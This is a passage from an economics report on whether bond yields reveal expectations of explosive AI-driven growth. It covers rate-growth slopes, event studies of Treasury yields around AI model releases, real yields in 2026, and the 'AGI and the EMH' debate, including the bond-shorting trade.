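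Those deposit rates were not market rates. Governments set or capped what banks could pay, restricted foreign investment by households, and directed cheap credit to favoured industries. At a real rate near zero, firms wanted to borrow far more than banks could lend, so banks chose who received loans. South Korean firms that could not get bank loans borrowed in an informal "curb" market, where they often paid 40 per cent a year or more, before adjusting for inflation, in the 1960s and early 1970s. Curb lenders took large risks, so the curb rate was not the safe rate either. The rate that would have balanced saving and borrowing was probably between the deposit rate and the curb rate.

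In China investment took about 40 per cent of output and capital received about half of national income. With growth at 10 per cent and depreciation at 5 per cent, the formula used earlier gives a return on capital of about 14 per cent (own arithmetic). Households with bank deposits received little of that return. A controlled financial system can therefore hold the safe rate near zero for decades while the return on capital is high. This matters for an AI boom, because a government might cap interest rates to limit its own borrowing costs.

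High saving also helped to keep rates low. Families in these countries saved a large share of their income even though they could expect to be much richer later, contrary to the simple Ramsey logic. Many had little public insurance against illness, unemployment or old age, and young families found it hard to borrow. The precautionary motive described earlier would produce the same behaviour.

China saved more than it invested at home, and in 2007 it lent about 10 per cent of its output abroad. Gormsen and Lazarus find that net capital inflows can lower the pure-discounting part of a country's interest rate, and that estimated changes in this part match the pattern of flows between countries. Rapid growth in China may therefore have lowered rates in the United States through Chinese saving, although the Ramsey rule predicts that China would borrow.

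Even when money can move freely across borders, a single country is a poor test of the link between growth and interest rates. Suppose a country accounts for 5 per cent of world consumption, θ is 1, and the country's growth rises from 2 to 12 per cent. World consumption growth rises by only half a percentage point, and so does the interest rate, which is the same in every country (own arithmetic). A comparison of countries would show no link between growth and rates, even though the Ramsey rule held exactly for the world as a whole. If AI raised growth everywhere, there would be no slower-growing countries to borrow from, so rates could rise much more than comparisons between countries suggest.

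### Extending the line to 30 per cent

With the average slope of 0.53, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 per cent would raise the real rate by about 15 percentage points, from the ten-year TIPS yield of 2.91 per cent to about 18 per cent. This assumes a linear relationship. The exact formula, which accounts for compounding, gives 17 per cent with θ = 0.53.

The table repeats the straight-line calculation with other slopes, all taken from the comparisons of changes. The lowest is the bottom of the 95 per cent confidence interval around the smallest of the twelve estimates from those comparisons. The last column gives the share of output the world would have to invest for the return on capital to match the resulting real rate. It uses the earlier return formula, with capital's share at one third, depreciation at 5 per cent and Rachel's risk premium of 4.5 points (own arithmetic).

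| Slope | Rise in the real rate | Real rate at 30% growth | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (bottom of the interval) | 1.5 points | 4.4% | 84% |
| 0.23 (smallest estimate from changes) | 6.4 points | 9.4% | 62% |
| 0.53 (average) | 14.8 points | 17.8% | 43% |
| 0.99 (largest estimate) | 27.7 points | 30.6% | 29% |

The data on rates and growth do not rule out the top row, in which a boom would leave the real rate at about the record level of January 2000. But that row implies investing 84 per cent of output, which is implausible as long as production needs workers, since no economy has come close to that share. Even the average slope implies that the whole world would invest about as large a share of its output as China does.

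The calculation's main weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond the data. A country's ten-year growth forecast seldom moves by more than a point or two within a few years. To limit the influence of outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped every observation where the forecast for GDP growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, though including these observations did not change the signs of the estimates. A 28-point change is 56 times that limit. Over such a range, θ could change, and people might share in growth less evenly than they did in the years that produced the forecasts.

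The line also works poorly for forecasting growth from yields, even at ordinary growth rates. In a footnote, Chow and colleagues used their data on actual growth to make such forecasts from yields at the end of 2022, warning that this took the results "far too seriously". A US ten-year real yield of 1.6 per cent implied growth of 2.6 per cent a year over the next decade, and a British yield of −0.2 per cent implied 0.7 per cent. If both forecasts lie on one line, the current US yield of 2.91 per cent implies growth of 4 per cent a year until 2036 (own arithmetic), about twice what long-run forecasts usually assume. Something other than growth expectations may have raised the yield.

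Halperin, one of the three authors, makes a similar distinction in the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thinks it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether people expected growth of 5 per cent, whereas growth of 10 or 30 per cent would raise rates a great deal. The average slope supports this. Growth of 5 per cent would add about 1.6 points to the real rate, which is less than long-term rates have risen since the pandemic, a rise he thinks is probably due to monetary policy. Growth of 10 per cent would add about 4.2 points, taking the ten-year real yield to roughly 7 per cent (own arithmetic), well above the record.

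All of these slopes come from economies in which workers were essential. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, where machines end up doing all the work, the return on capital rises from 6 to 40 per cent as growth rises from 2 to 18 per cent. That is a slope of about 2 (own calculation), twice the largest historical estimate.

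## How bond yields have moved on AI news

Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around major AI model releases. A release that makes investors expect faster growth should instead push long-term real yields up, since real rates rose with expected growth in the data that Chow and colleagues collected.

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 model release dates between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and December 2025. The models come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard where users compare chatbot answers. Andrews and Farboodi studied government bonds rather than shares because share prices also change when people revise their profit forecasts. A government bond's payments don't depend on profits, so its price more directly reflects how much investors value money at a later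 date.

One study tracked Treasury yields for 15 trading days before and after each AI model release, and separately for 30 days on each side. The windows start before the release because news leaks. For example, the testing organisation METR had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. On average, yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) and were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the fall seems to have come in the 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain that timing, but so could an unrelated cause.

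Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many windows overlap. To avoid crediting one release with another's effect, Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that assumes that every release has the same effect and that overlapping effects add up. Even so, the shorter windows cover all but about ten trading days of 2025 (own count), which leaves almost no ordinary days that year for comparison.

### Could the fall be chance?

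A fall of 10 basis points over a few weeks could easily be chance, since the ten-year TIPS yield rose six times as much between May and September 2026. Andrews and Farboodi used two methods to check whether the fall was chance.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. If few of the random sets produce a change as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This test assumes that release dates are effectively random within a year. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real dates and sliding the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It needs many months of data after the last release, so it covers only 22 of the 30 dates (own count).

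They also sorted the releases by how forecasts on the site Metaculus changed. Forecasters there predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests, including robotics and a long conversation in which it must pass for human. The median predicted date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13.

Testing many maturities makes it more likely that at least one will appear to respond by chance, so the table gives p-values corrected for testing them all together. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

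| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which forecasts moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 after which forecasts moved earlier | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which forecasts moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 after which forecasts moved later | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

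For all releases together, only the permutation test with the short window is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.039). Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller of the two p-values to allow for the choice between windows, which raises it to 0.078 (own arithmetic). The result for the 17 good-news releases is much stronger, with doubled p-values of 0.014 in the permutation test and 0.06 in the time-shift test.

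A third test compares the size of each yield change with the size of the forecast change. In the short window, the more the forecast date moved forward, the more yields fell. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. In the longer window, the correlation is no longer statistically significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.441.

Andrews and Farboodi tested how robust the fall in yields around the 17 good-news releases is. One release date, 14 March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but leaving out any single date changes little. Without certain pairs or trios of dates, the fall remains but is no longer statistically significant. At long maturities, it holds when they control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they draw the random comparison dates only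 from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. Yields also fell around the releases in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek makes the fall less statistically significant.

I think this is fair evidence that yields fell around the releases that most impressed forecasters. But it comes from 17 events in three years, and the result is weaker in the longer window.

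### From yields to beliefs

To infer how beliefs changed from the fall in yields, Andrews and Farboodi used real forward rates for periods starting ten years ahead. They compared the change in these rates around releases with the average change over all dates, and found that each release lowered them by 0.098 percentage points. In the formula from the section on risk, r = ρ + h + θμ − ½θ²v, this fall could reflect lower expected growth (μ), a lower yearly hazard (h) or greater uncertainty (v).

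Forward rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon from 11 to 20 years. Greater uncertainty would have lowered them more at longer horizons, so the paper concludes that uncertainty played little part. If the whole change came from growth and θ is 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. With θ = 1, the figure would be 0.098 (own arithmetic).

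If the change came instead from the yearly probability of an extreme event, the average release lowered that probability by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme event here means any event after which money no longer matters, including extinction and an abundance so great that everyone has all they want.

Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected yearly growth or 2.93 points in expected yearly hazard. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors in November 2022 would have needed to expect a yearly hazard of at least 2.93 per cent, beginning ten years later. That hazard implies a 59 per cent chance of extinction or limitless abundance within any thirty years. The effect on yields is also hard to believe. TIPS with more than ten years to run yielded 2.45 per cent on average in 2025, so without the AI releases they would have yielded more than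 5 per cent, above the record for ten-year TIPS (own arithmetic).

Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible. The model assumes that people can insure one another against every risk, and that AI's effect on long-run growth doesn't depend on when an extreme event occurs. The second assumption is odd for AI, since a more powerful system might bring both faster growth and greater danger. Multiplying by 30 is also questionable, because the releases may not all have conveyed the same kind of news.

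They also tested whether a change in the chance of extinction or abundance could be the only cause. If either event makes all money worthless, a higher chance of it lowers the prices of an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS of the same maturity by the same proportion. But around releases, the prices of long-dated ordinary Treasuries rose more than those of TIPS, so something else must have changed too, probably expected inflation.

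### Opposite moves after open releases

Almost all the models in the main sample are closed, meaning the company keeps the parameters secret and sells access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) extends an earlier version of the study to 47 models, 23 of them open. The table shows the change in the thirty-year bond yield, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after.

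| Thirty-year bond | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| TIPS | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

The average change across all the releases was close to zero. The difference between open and closed models is the most reliable of these results, with p-values below 0.01 for Treasuries and between 0.01 and 0.04 for TIPS. The rise after open releases is less certain, and in some tests it was indistinguishable from the general trend.

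Open models usually lag behind the best closed ones, and Chinese companies are more likely to release them. But neither a model's quality nor its distance from the best available model consistently affected yields, and open models from China had much the same effect as other open models. He also found no consistent difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with the main result of Andrews and Farboodi.

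Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both types of release, so yields should have moved in the same direction if they responded only to how soon powerful AI would arrive. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from a model, or that open models lead many more companies to borrow and invest. He also acknowledges that release dates may coincide with other market news.

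### The neutral rate rose, but not around AI releases

Christensen and Rudebusch asked which news had caused the US neutral rate to rise by about one percentage point since 2020. They used four models that produce daily estimates of the short-term real rate investors expect five to ten years ahead. The models remove the term premium from bond yields, and two also remove a premium for bonds that are hard to trade.

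For each type of news, they added up only the changes in the neutral rate over three-day windows around the relevant dates. The table gives the range across the four models, in basis points, for the period from each estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to the end of September 2025.

| Days included | Change in the neutral rate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +96 to +147 | +116 |
| Around 52 fiscal events | +17 to +34 | +23 |
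| Around 26 AI releases | −23 to −35 | −28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −6 to −39 | −23 |

Fiscal events, such as election results and official cost estimates for new laws, account for about a fifth of the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch think this is probably an overestimate because their list of events is broad. AI releases lowered the neutral rate, which agrees with Andrews and Farboodi's finding even though the windows are much shorter.

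Over the 75 trading days in the AI windows, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by a total of about 97 basis points and the real forward rate for years six to ten fell by about 63. The neutral rate fell by 28 basis points, so more than half of the fall in the forward rate came from the premiums that the models remove (own arithmetic). The fall in the forward rate is not statistically significant on its own.

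Christensen and Rudebusch prefer short windows because other economic news can easily affect yields over 31 or 61 days. They think investors with money at stake quickly work out what news means. Andrews and Farboodi use long windows mainly because information leaks before a release, but also because markets can be slow to react afterwards. Björkegren notes that Nvidia's shares plunged on 27 January 2025, which commentators attributed to DeepSeek's R1 model, released a week earlier. A three-day window around the release would have missed the fall.

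The events in the table don't explain the rise in the neutral rate. Christensen and Rudebusch included Federal Reserve meetings because Hillenbrand (2025) found that the entire long decline in Treasury yields took place around them, which suggests that investors wait for the central bank before revising their long-run expectations. That pattern ended in 2020. Most of the rise in the neutral rate came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so AI cannot explain the early part. Neutral rates have also risen in many other countries, so Christensen and Rudebusch suspect a global cause, such as a shift in saving and investment or barriers to trade and capital flows.

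### Growth that makes government debt safer

Yields on US government debt could fall even if AI releases made investors more optimistic about growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from the fact that taxes pay for the debt. Faster growth raises tax revenue almost immediately but raises government spending much less, since spending on Medicare, for example, depends on how many people reach 65. According to Congressional Budget Office rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, leaving more money to repay bondholders.

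They calculated how faster productivity growth would change the value of the debt over the CBO's thirty-year projection. To include the usual effect of growth on rates, they let the long-run real interest rate rise by as much as productivity growth. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth still raises the value of the debt by 1.3 trillion dollars, about 4 per cent of its market value of 32.1 trillion. Without the rise in the real rate, the gain would be 2.5 trillion. They estimate that Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points if markets priced this in fully, although a note to the same article puts the fall at 101.

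They find that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 AI releases. If each 0.1 points of growth moves the yield by 70 basis points, investors need only have raised their growth forecast by 0.013 points (own arithmetic). Unlike the conversion above, this one does not require extreme beliefs.

On the CBO's projections, the government's budget deficits over the next thirty years, before interest, have a net present value of 12.5 trillion dollars. So the debt has value today only because investors expect large surpluses after 2055. Kung and colleagues also warn that Congress may give extra revenue back to voters, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

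Even if they are right, faster growth can at most remove the compensation for default, inflation and other risks that yields already contain. With θ = 1, growth of 30 per cent would add about 28 percentage points to the safe rate, far more than any plausible estimate of that compensation. Better public finances could therefore hide a small rise in expected growth but not an explosive one.

### Testing the explanations

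A good explanation has to account for why yields fell around AI releases that brought forecasts forward but did not clearly rise around disappointing ones. If good news lowers yields, bad news should normally raise them.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases were not really bad news. The probability on another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 good releases and 0.5 points around the 13 disappointing ones. If yields fell in proportion, the fall around the disappointing releases would be about 40 per cent as large as around the good ones (own arithmetic), which would be hard to detect with 13 events. But almost all of this movement dates from 2022 and 2023, because the probability has stayed above 95 per cent since then.

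The standard model can explain a fall in yields only if faster progress in AI lowered expected consumption growth or made an extreme event seem less likely. Expected growth could fall if AI harms most consumers. A lower chance of an extreme event would mean that people felt safer as powerful AI came closer, or that they thought limitless abundance had become less likely.

The explanations described earlier, in which the gains from AI go to a few owners, fit the difference between closed and open models quite well, since a closed model gives more of the profit to one company. They fit share prices less well. If good releases made shareholders richer, share prices should have risen, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they did around random dates. Some of the gains may have gone to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares the public could not buy.

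**Safer government debt.** In Kung and colleagues' model, one extra point of growth raises the value of the debt by 108 per cent, and one point less lowers it by 87 per cent. Bad news should therefore raise yields about four fifths as much as good news lowers them (own arithmetic), so this asymmetry is too small to explain the results.

Other evidence also weakens the fiscal explanation. The price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around releases, although Andrews and Farboodi looked only at five-year contracts. Corporate bond yields fell along with Treasury yields around good releases. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened, but it narrowed slightly around good releases and widened around disappointing ones. These gaps are hard to interpret because AI news may also have changed the companies' own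 risk.

TIPS yields are a further problem for the fiscal explanation. In the note that puts the total effect at 101 basis points, Kung and colleagues attribute 39 of them to lower expected inflation, which should not affect TIPS yields. But in the three-day windows of Christensen and Rudebusch, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by 1.29 basis points a day and the ordinary ten-year yield by 1.32, so almost none of the fall came from inflation. The fiscal explanation also does not account for the fall in the neutral rate, which excludes the term premium. If open models make the economy grow, they too should raise tax revenue, yet yields rose after their release.

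If good AI news makes companies want to build more data centres, they will borrow more and yields should rise. Yields fell around closed releases, but this borrowing could explain why they rose after open ones.

No single explanation for the fall in yields passes every test. Some imply that investors raised their growth forecasts and others that they lowered them, so the fall doesn't show which they did.

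### Real yields in 2026

The three event studies end in 2025. In late November 2026 the ten-year TIPS yield was 2.78 per cent, according to *US-Anleihen*, up from about 1.8 per cent a year earlier. The table shows the rise during 2026, using the monthly average for May, three Treasury auctions listed in Aktiencheck's *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) and the latest market yield.

| Date in 2026 | Ten-year real yield |
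|---|---|
| May (average) | 2.04% |
| 23 July (auction) | 2.44% |
| September (auction) | 2.65% |
| 19 November (auction) | 2.90% |
| 2 December | 2.91% |

The November yield was the highest at a ten-year TIPS auction since July 2002. Ordinary Treasury yields also rose, with the ten-year at 5.07 per cent in early December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found in September that most of the rise in ordinary yields since late February came from real yields.

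US consumer prices rose by 3.8 per cent in the year to October, on the measure the Federal Reserve targets. But the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields at the November auction implied average inflation of only 2.15 per cent over the next ten years, the lowest at such an auction since January 2021. Higher expected inflation therefore can't directly explain the rise in real yields.

Inflation has an indirect effect through the Federal Reserve. In November investors expected it to keep raising its policy rate, as the other *US-Anleihen* report describes. If investors raise their forecast of the short-term real rate by one percentage point for the next three years, the ten-year yield rises by 0.3 points. This can't explain much of the rise in thirty-year yields from 2.47 per cent at the February auction to 3.28 per cent on 2 December. For this effect alone to produce that rise, investors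 would have to expect the short-term real rate to be about five points higher for five years (own arithmetic).

Part of the measured rise may also be specific to TIPS. According to the Tipswatch site, the breakeven rate of 2.15 per cent was highly unlikely as a forecast of inflation and reflected that week's market turmoil. If investors expected 2.5 per cent inflation, the real yield on ordinary Treasuries was 2.55 per cent at the time of the auction, and the other 0.35 percentage points of the 2.90 per cent TIPS yield were compensation for holding TIPS (own arithmetic).

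**Deficits.** Estimates of how much government borrowing raises interest rates vary widely. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a survey by Gust and Skaperdas (2024) in which a lasting increase in the deficit of 1 per cent of GDP adds between 1 and 6 basis points to long-term real yields. Laubach (2009) put the effect at about 25 basis points. To explain a one-percentage-point rise in yields, the projected deficit would have to rise by 4 per cent of GDP on Laubach's estimate, and by almost 17 per cent on the survey's highest estimate (own arithmetic).

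Yields can also rise because investors pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that this premium has shrunk and that Treasuries now sell off on bad fiscal news. A smaller premium would raise yields on existing debt even if the government borrowed no more than planned, and it would make the return on Treasuries a poorer measure of the safe rate in the Ramsey rule.

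**AI investment.** An investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put AI spending at 750 to 850 billion dollars a year and compared it to a federal stimulus programme. That is about 2.5 per cent of US GDP. If it affects interest rates in the same way as government borrowing, the estimates above imply a rise of 3 to 60 basis points (own arithmetic). The low end would be too small to see in the data, while the high end would explain more than half of the past year's rise. The effect over that year should be smaller, because companies were already spending heavily on AI in 2025.

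The type of borrowing also affects yields. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) says that data centres lead companies to sell long-term bonds, which compete with long-term Treasuries for the same buyers. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that the effect on Treasury yields is strongest when the two kinds of bond are close substitutes. The safest AI companies pay little more than the government to borrow, but since late 2025 the extra yield on many large technology companies' bonds has been rising towards normal levels for corporate debt.

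In May, the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan attributed some of that month's rise in bond yields to an oil shock linked to Iran, but thought the scale of AI investment was perhaps a bigger cause. That view is compatible with a fall in yields around model releases, because investors learn about spending plans mostly from earnings reports, which come out on other days. Andrews and Farboodi avoided earnings dates because the reports also contain news about profits, so their results provide little evidence about how yields respond to investment plans.

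## Do low bond yields show that explosive growth is unlikely?

Bond yields moved only a little on AI news, and those moves have several possible explanations. The level of yields may be more informative, because even a modest chance of explosive growth during the life of a thirty-year bond should raise its yield. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues used this idea to test forecasts of powerful AI in *AGI and the EMH*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers expected such AI soon. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information. The argument has four steps.

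1. Transformative AI would raise long-term real interest rates before it arrived, whether people expected it to make them rich or to kill them.
2. Investors have strong incentives to price in such a prospect.
3. Long-term real interest rates were low.
4. So either investors did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years, or they were wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

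The thirty-year TIPS yield averaged 0.7 per cent in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 per cent. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4 per cent. Austria's hundred-year bond, which is not protected against inflation, yielded less than 3 per cent.

One reader suggested that TIPS yields might look too low if investors expected AI to make prices fall. The US Treasury repays at least the original principal of a TIPS, so its holder would earn more than the quoted yield if prices fell. But British inflation-linked bonds lack this guarantee, and they yielded even less.

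### How much higher yields should have been

To quantify the first step, Chow and colleagues put a forecast into the exact Euler equation, with θ = 1 and ρ at 1 per cent. They used Ajeya Cotra's estimates to set the yearly chance of transformative AI at 2 per cent until 2030, 3 per cent until 2036 and 4 per cent until 2052. They assumed that the arrival of such AI would bring a 15 per cent chance of human extinction, and that growth would otherwise jump from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year.

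The model gave a thirty-year real rate of 5.9 per cent with AI and 2.8 per cent without it. Because the rate without AI was already above the actual yield of 1.6 per cent, the analysis relied on the difference of about three points between the two modelled rates.

The result barely depends on whether AI is dangerous. When they raised the chance of extinction on arrival from 0 to 100 per cent, the rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent, because a long bond is almost worthless after either a boom or an extinction. The ceiling derived earlier, −ln(1 − p)/T, is therefore close to all their results. The table shows their forecasts with the ceiling for each. The two middle columns are this report's own calculations, and rises are in percentage points.

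| Forecast | Chance within 30 years | Ceiling on the rise | Rise in their model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Cotra, about 45% by 2043 | 63% | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.9 | 13.0 |

They concluded that investors did not share Cotra's forecast or any shorter one, and that yields ruled out the last two rows decisively.

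### Would people save less?

The first step assumes that people save less if they expect the world to end or expect to become much richer. A common objection is that savings won't matter if the world ends, so a sensible person plans for the futures in which they survive.

Suppose a woman has 1 million dollars to last fifty years, the interest rate is zero, θ is 1 and she is not impatient. She spends 20,000 dollars a year. If she then learns that there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone will die in five years, her best plan is to spend about 36,400 a year until then and 18,200 a year afterwards if she survives. She saves less because she may die before she can spend her savings. But switching plans benefits her only as much as spending 3 per cent more every year would (own arithmetic). Many people would not bother to switch, and if enough of them did not, interest rates could stay well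 below what the Euler equation implies.

Other readers thought AI would first bring job losses, industrial upheaval or war, all of which lead people to save more. Chow and colleagues had tested a milder version of this and found that, even with a 20 per cent chance that the economy stops growing by 2053, Cotra's forecast raised the thirty-year rate by 2.1 percentage points. But a disaster that cuts consumption would lower rates more than zero growth would. As the section on risk showed, a 5 per cent chance that bondholders' consumption halves can cancel most of the effect of a 20 per cent chance of a boom.

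Another economist, who had simulated automation across the world's regions, objected that Asia's growing middle class saves a lot, which pushes interest rates down. In his simulations, rates still fell between now and 2050 if automation went five times as fast as in the past. At ten times the past speed, they ended up almost 50 per cent higher than in 2023. One of the post's authors replied that thriftier savers could lower their estimate by at most one percentage point, because ρ was only 1 per cent. The economist answered that ρ could also be negative, as it is for people who want to spend more in retirement than in youth.

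### Who would move the price?

The second step drew the most criticism. Chow and colleagues gave two examples of investors working out something difficult. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices suggested that investors had identified the company responsible before any official finding. After the US tested hydrogen bombs in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that the share price of lithium producers had risen by 461 per cent, and inferred that the bombs contained lithium. Both cases involve pricing the shares of particular companies just after a public event, which is much easier than pricing a possible change in world growth twenty years away.

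Critics cited the Covid pandemic as a case in which markets reacted late. The S&P 500 was at a record high in mid-February 2020 and fell by 32 per cent over the following month. Some forum users had been preparing for a pandemic since late January. A defender of the market pointed out that on 21 February, just after the fall began, several countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases for the first time. Investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading.

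A reader who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund confirmed that nobody in those markets talked about AI raising growth. He said bond traders rarely price in events more than one or two years ahead, because a war or a terrorist attack could ruin the bet in the meantime. He also expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates and buy bonds if a speculative rise in yields threatened the economy.

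Chow and colleagues replied that the best-informed traders have the most to gain and so trade the most, which makes prices reflect their views even if nobody else has considered the subject. They cited two prominent investors, Cathie Wood, who expected artificial general intelligence within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son, who had raised 100 billion dollars for a fund on the expectation of superintelligence by 2047. But Wood and Son bet on technology companies, which does little to raise bond yields. Another reader estimated that less than 1 trillion dollars of capital was invested on the view that such AI would arrive by the 2030s, while private investors held about 17 trillion dollars of Treasuries alone.

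Even a well-informed trader who expects AI to cause human extinction may have no reason to bet on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, described the bet in the comments on *AGI and the EMH*: "If you're right, you're dead and not paid". A trader who is wrong loses money and perhaps a job. Traders normally bet on future events because they get paid once everyone agrees on what happened, but after an extinction nobody would be left to agree.

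*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reply published in April 2023, extends this argument to abundance. It describes a hypothetical machine that pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives, when money no longer matters. The payout would be useless to the machine's last owner, so nobody would buy it the day before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the machine is worthless from the start. On this view, yields would rise only if tens of millions of ordinary savers began to spend more, so yields reflect the expectations of the upper middle class more than those of experts.

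The argument fails if money keeps some value. If growth rises to 10 per cent and stays there for several years before anything more dramatic happens, yields will rise while traders can still enjoy their profits. The post's author later added that many investors who expect powerful AI soon still value savings in some of the outcomes they foresee.

Chow and colleagues also argued that a bet against bonds can pay off even if other investors never change their minds. Someone who sells a bond receives money now and owes it later, so they never have to repay it if the world ends first. This works for people who can spend the money, but a short seller, who borrows a bond to sell it, normally has to leave the proceeds with the broker as security. A pension fund could sell bonds it already owns, but its managers would not benefit personally from spending its members' money early.

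Bond yields reveal little about how likely professionals think sudden extinction is. They are more informative about a gradual boom, because professionals can profit from foreseeing one.

### The bond trade

Anyone convinced that yields were too low could try to profit. The post suggested short selling LTPZ, an exchange-traded fund that holds long-term inflation-linked Treasuries. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. The fund had a duration of 20 years, so a one-point rise in yields would lower its price by roughly 20 per cent. By this rule of thumb, a three-point rise would lower it by 60 per cent, though the exact fall for a single payment due in 20 years would be about 44 per cent (own arithmetic).

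The post also listed TTT, a fund that aims to gain three times as much each day as long-term Treasuries lose. By the same rule of thumb, it would gain 162 per cent from a three-point rise. Chow and colleagues estimate that private holders of Treasuries could together lose about 1 trillion dollars on bonds with more than ten years to run.

Betting against long-term bonds is expensive. One reader reported that borrowing LTPZ shares cost 7 per cent a year. TTT charges about 1 per cent, but it resets its position every day, so it loses money when prices swing back and forth. If bonds fall by 10 per cent one day and recover fully the next, a fund like TTT gains 30 per cent and then loses a third, leaving its owner down 13 per cent (own arithmetic). Between January 2019 and January 2023, TTT lost about 20 per cent even though the twenty-year Treasury yield rose by about one percentage point. In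 2022 alone, when yields rose steeply, it gained 150 per cent.

The return on the bet also depends on how quickly rates rise. A reader calculated that if rates rose by two percentage points over twenty years, the bet would earn about 1.9 per cent a year, counting the interest paid on the borrowed bonds and the interest received on cash. If the same rise happened overnight, it would earn 40 per cent at once. Chow and colleagues replied that the return should be judged against its risk, which is small for someone who is sure that yields are wrong. But even that person could run out of money if yields fell before they rose.

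The thirty-year real yield has since risen from 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022 to 3.28 per cent on 2 December 2026. The table shows what shorting a newly issued thirty-year TIPS paying 1.6 per cent would have earned before fees, in inflation-adjusted dollars per 100 dollars sold (own arithmetic). It assumes that interest on the sale proceeds just matched inflation.

| Date | Thirty-year real yield | Fall in the bond's price | Interest owed to the lender of the bond | Gain |
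|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2.47% | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 December 2026 | 3.28% | 29 | 6 | 23 |

Roughly half the gain came in the last ten months. A bet against ten-year bonds would still have been down about 3 dollars in November 2025, because the ten-year real yield was then only 0.2 percentage points higher than at the start. If the 7 per cent borrowing fee had applied throughout, it would have wiped out the entire gain.

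The trade made money, but this is weak evidence that investors came to expect explosive growth, because yields fell around AI releases and much of the rise in 2026 probably had other causes. Readers who instead bought shares in AI companies did far better. Nvidia's share price, for example, rose more than tenfold between January 2023 and the end of 2025.

The post also suggested borrowing money to spend now, for example on AI safety research. Suppose someone expects the same income next year if they survive, but sees a 50 per cent chance of extinction before then. They should borrow at any interest rate below 100 per cent, because they expect to repay only half the time. However, few lenders will make a large unsecured loan that falls due in fifteen years or more. A fixed-rate mortgage is the closest that most people can get. The bank can't demand more security when yields fall, so the borrower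 avoids the short seller's main risk. According to a reader's comment on *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, investors who expect transformative AI soon find cheap thirty-year mortgages attractive.

### Why share prices are a poorer gauge

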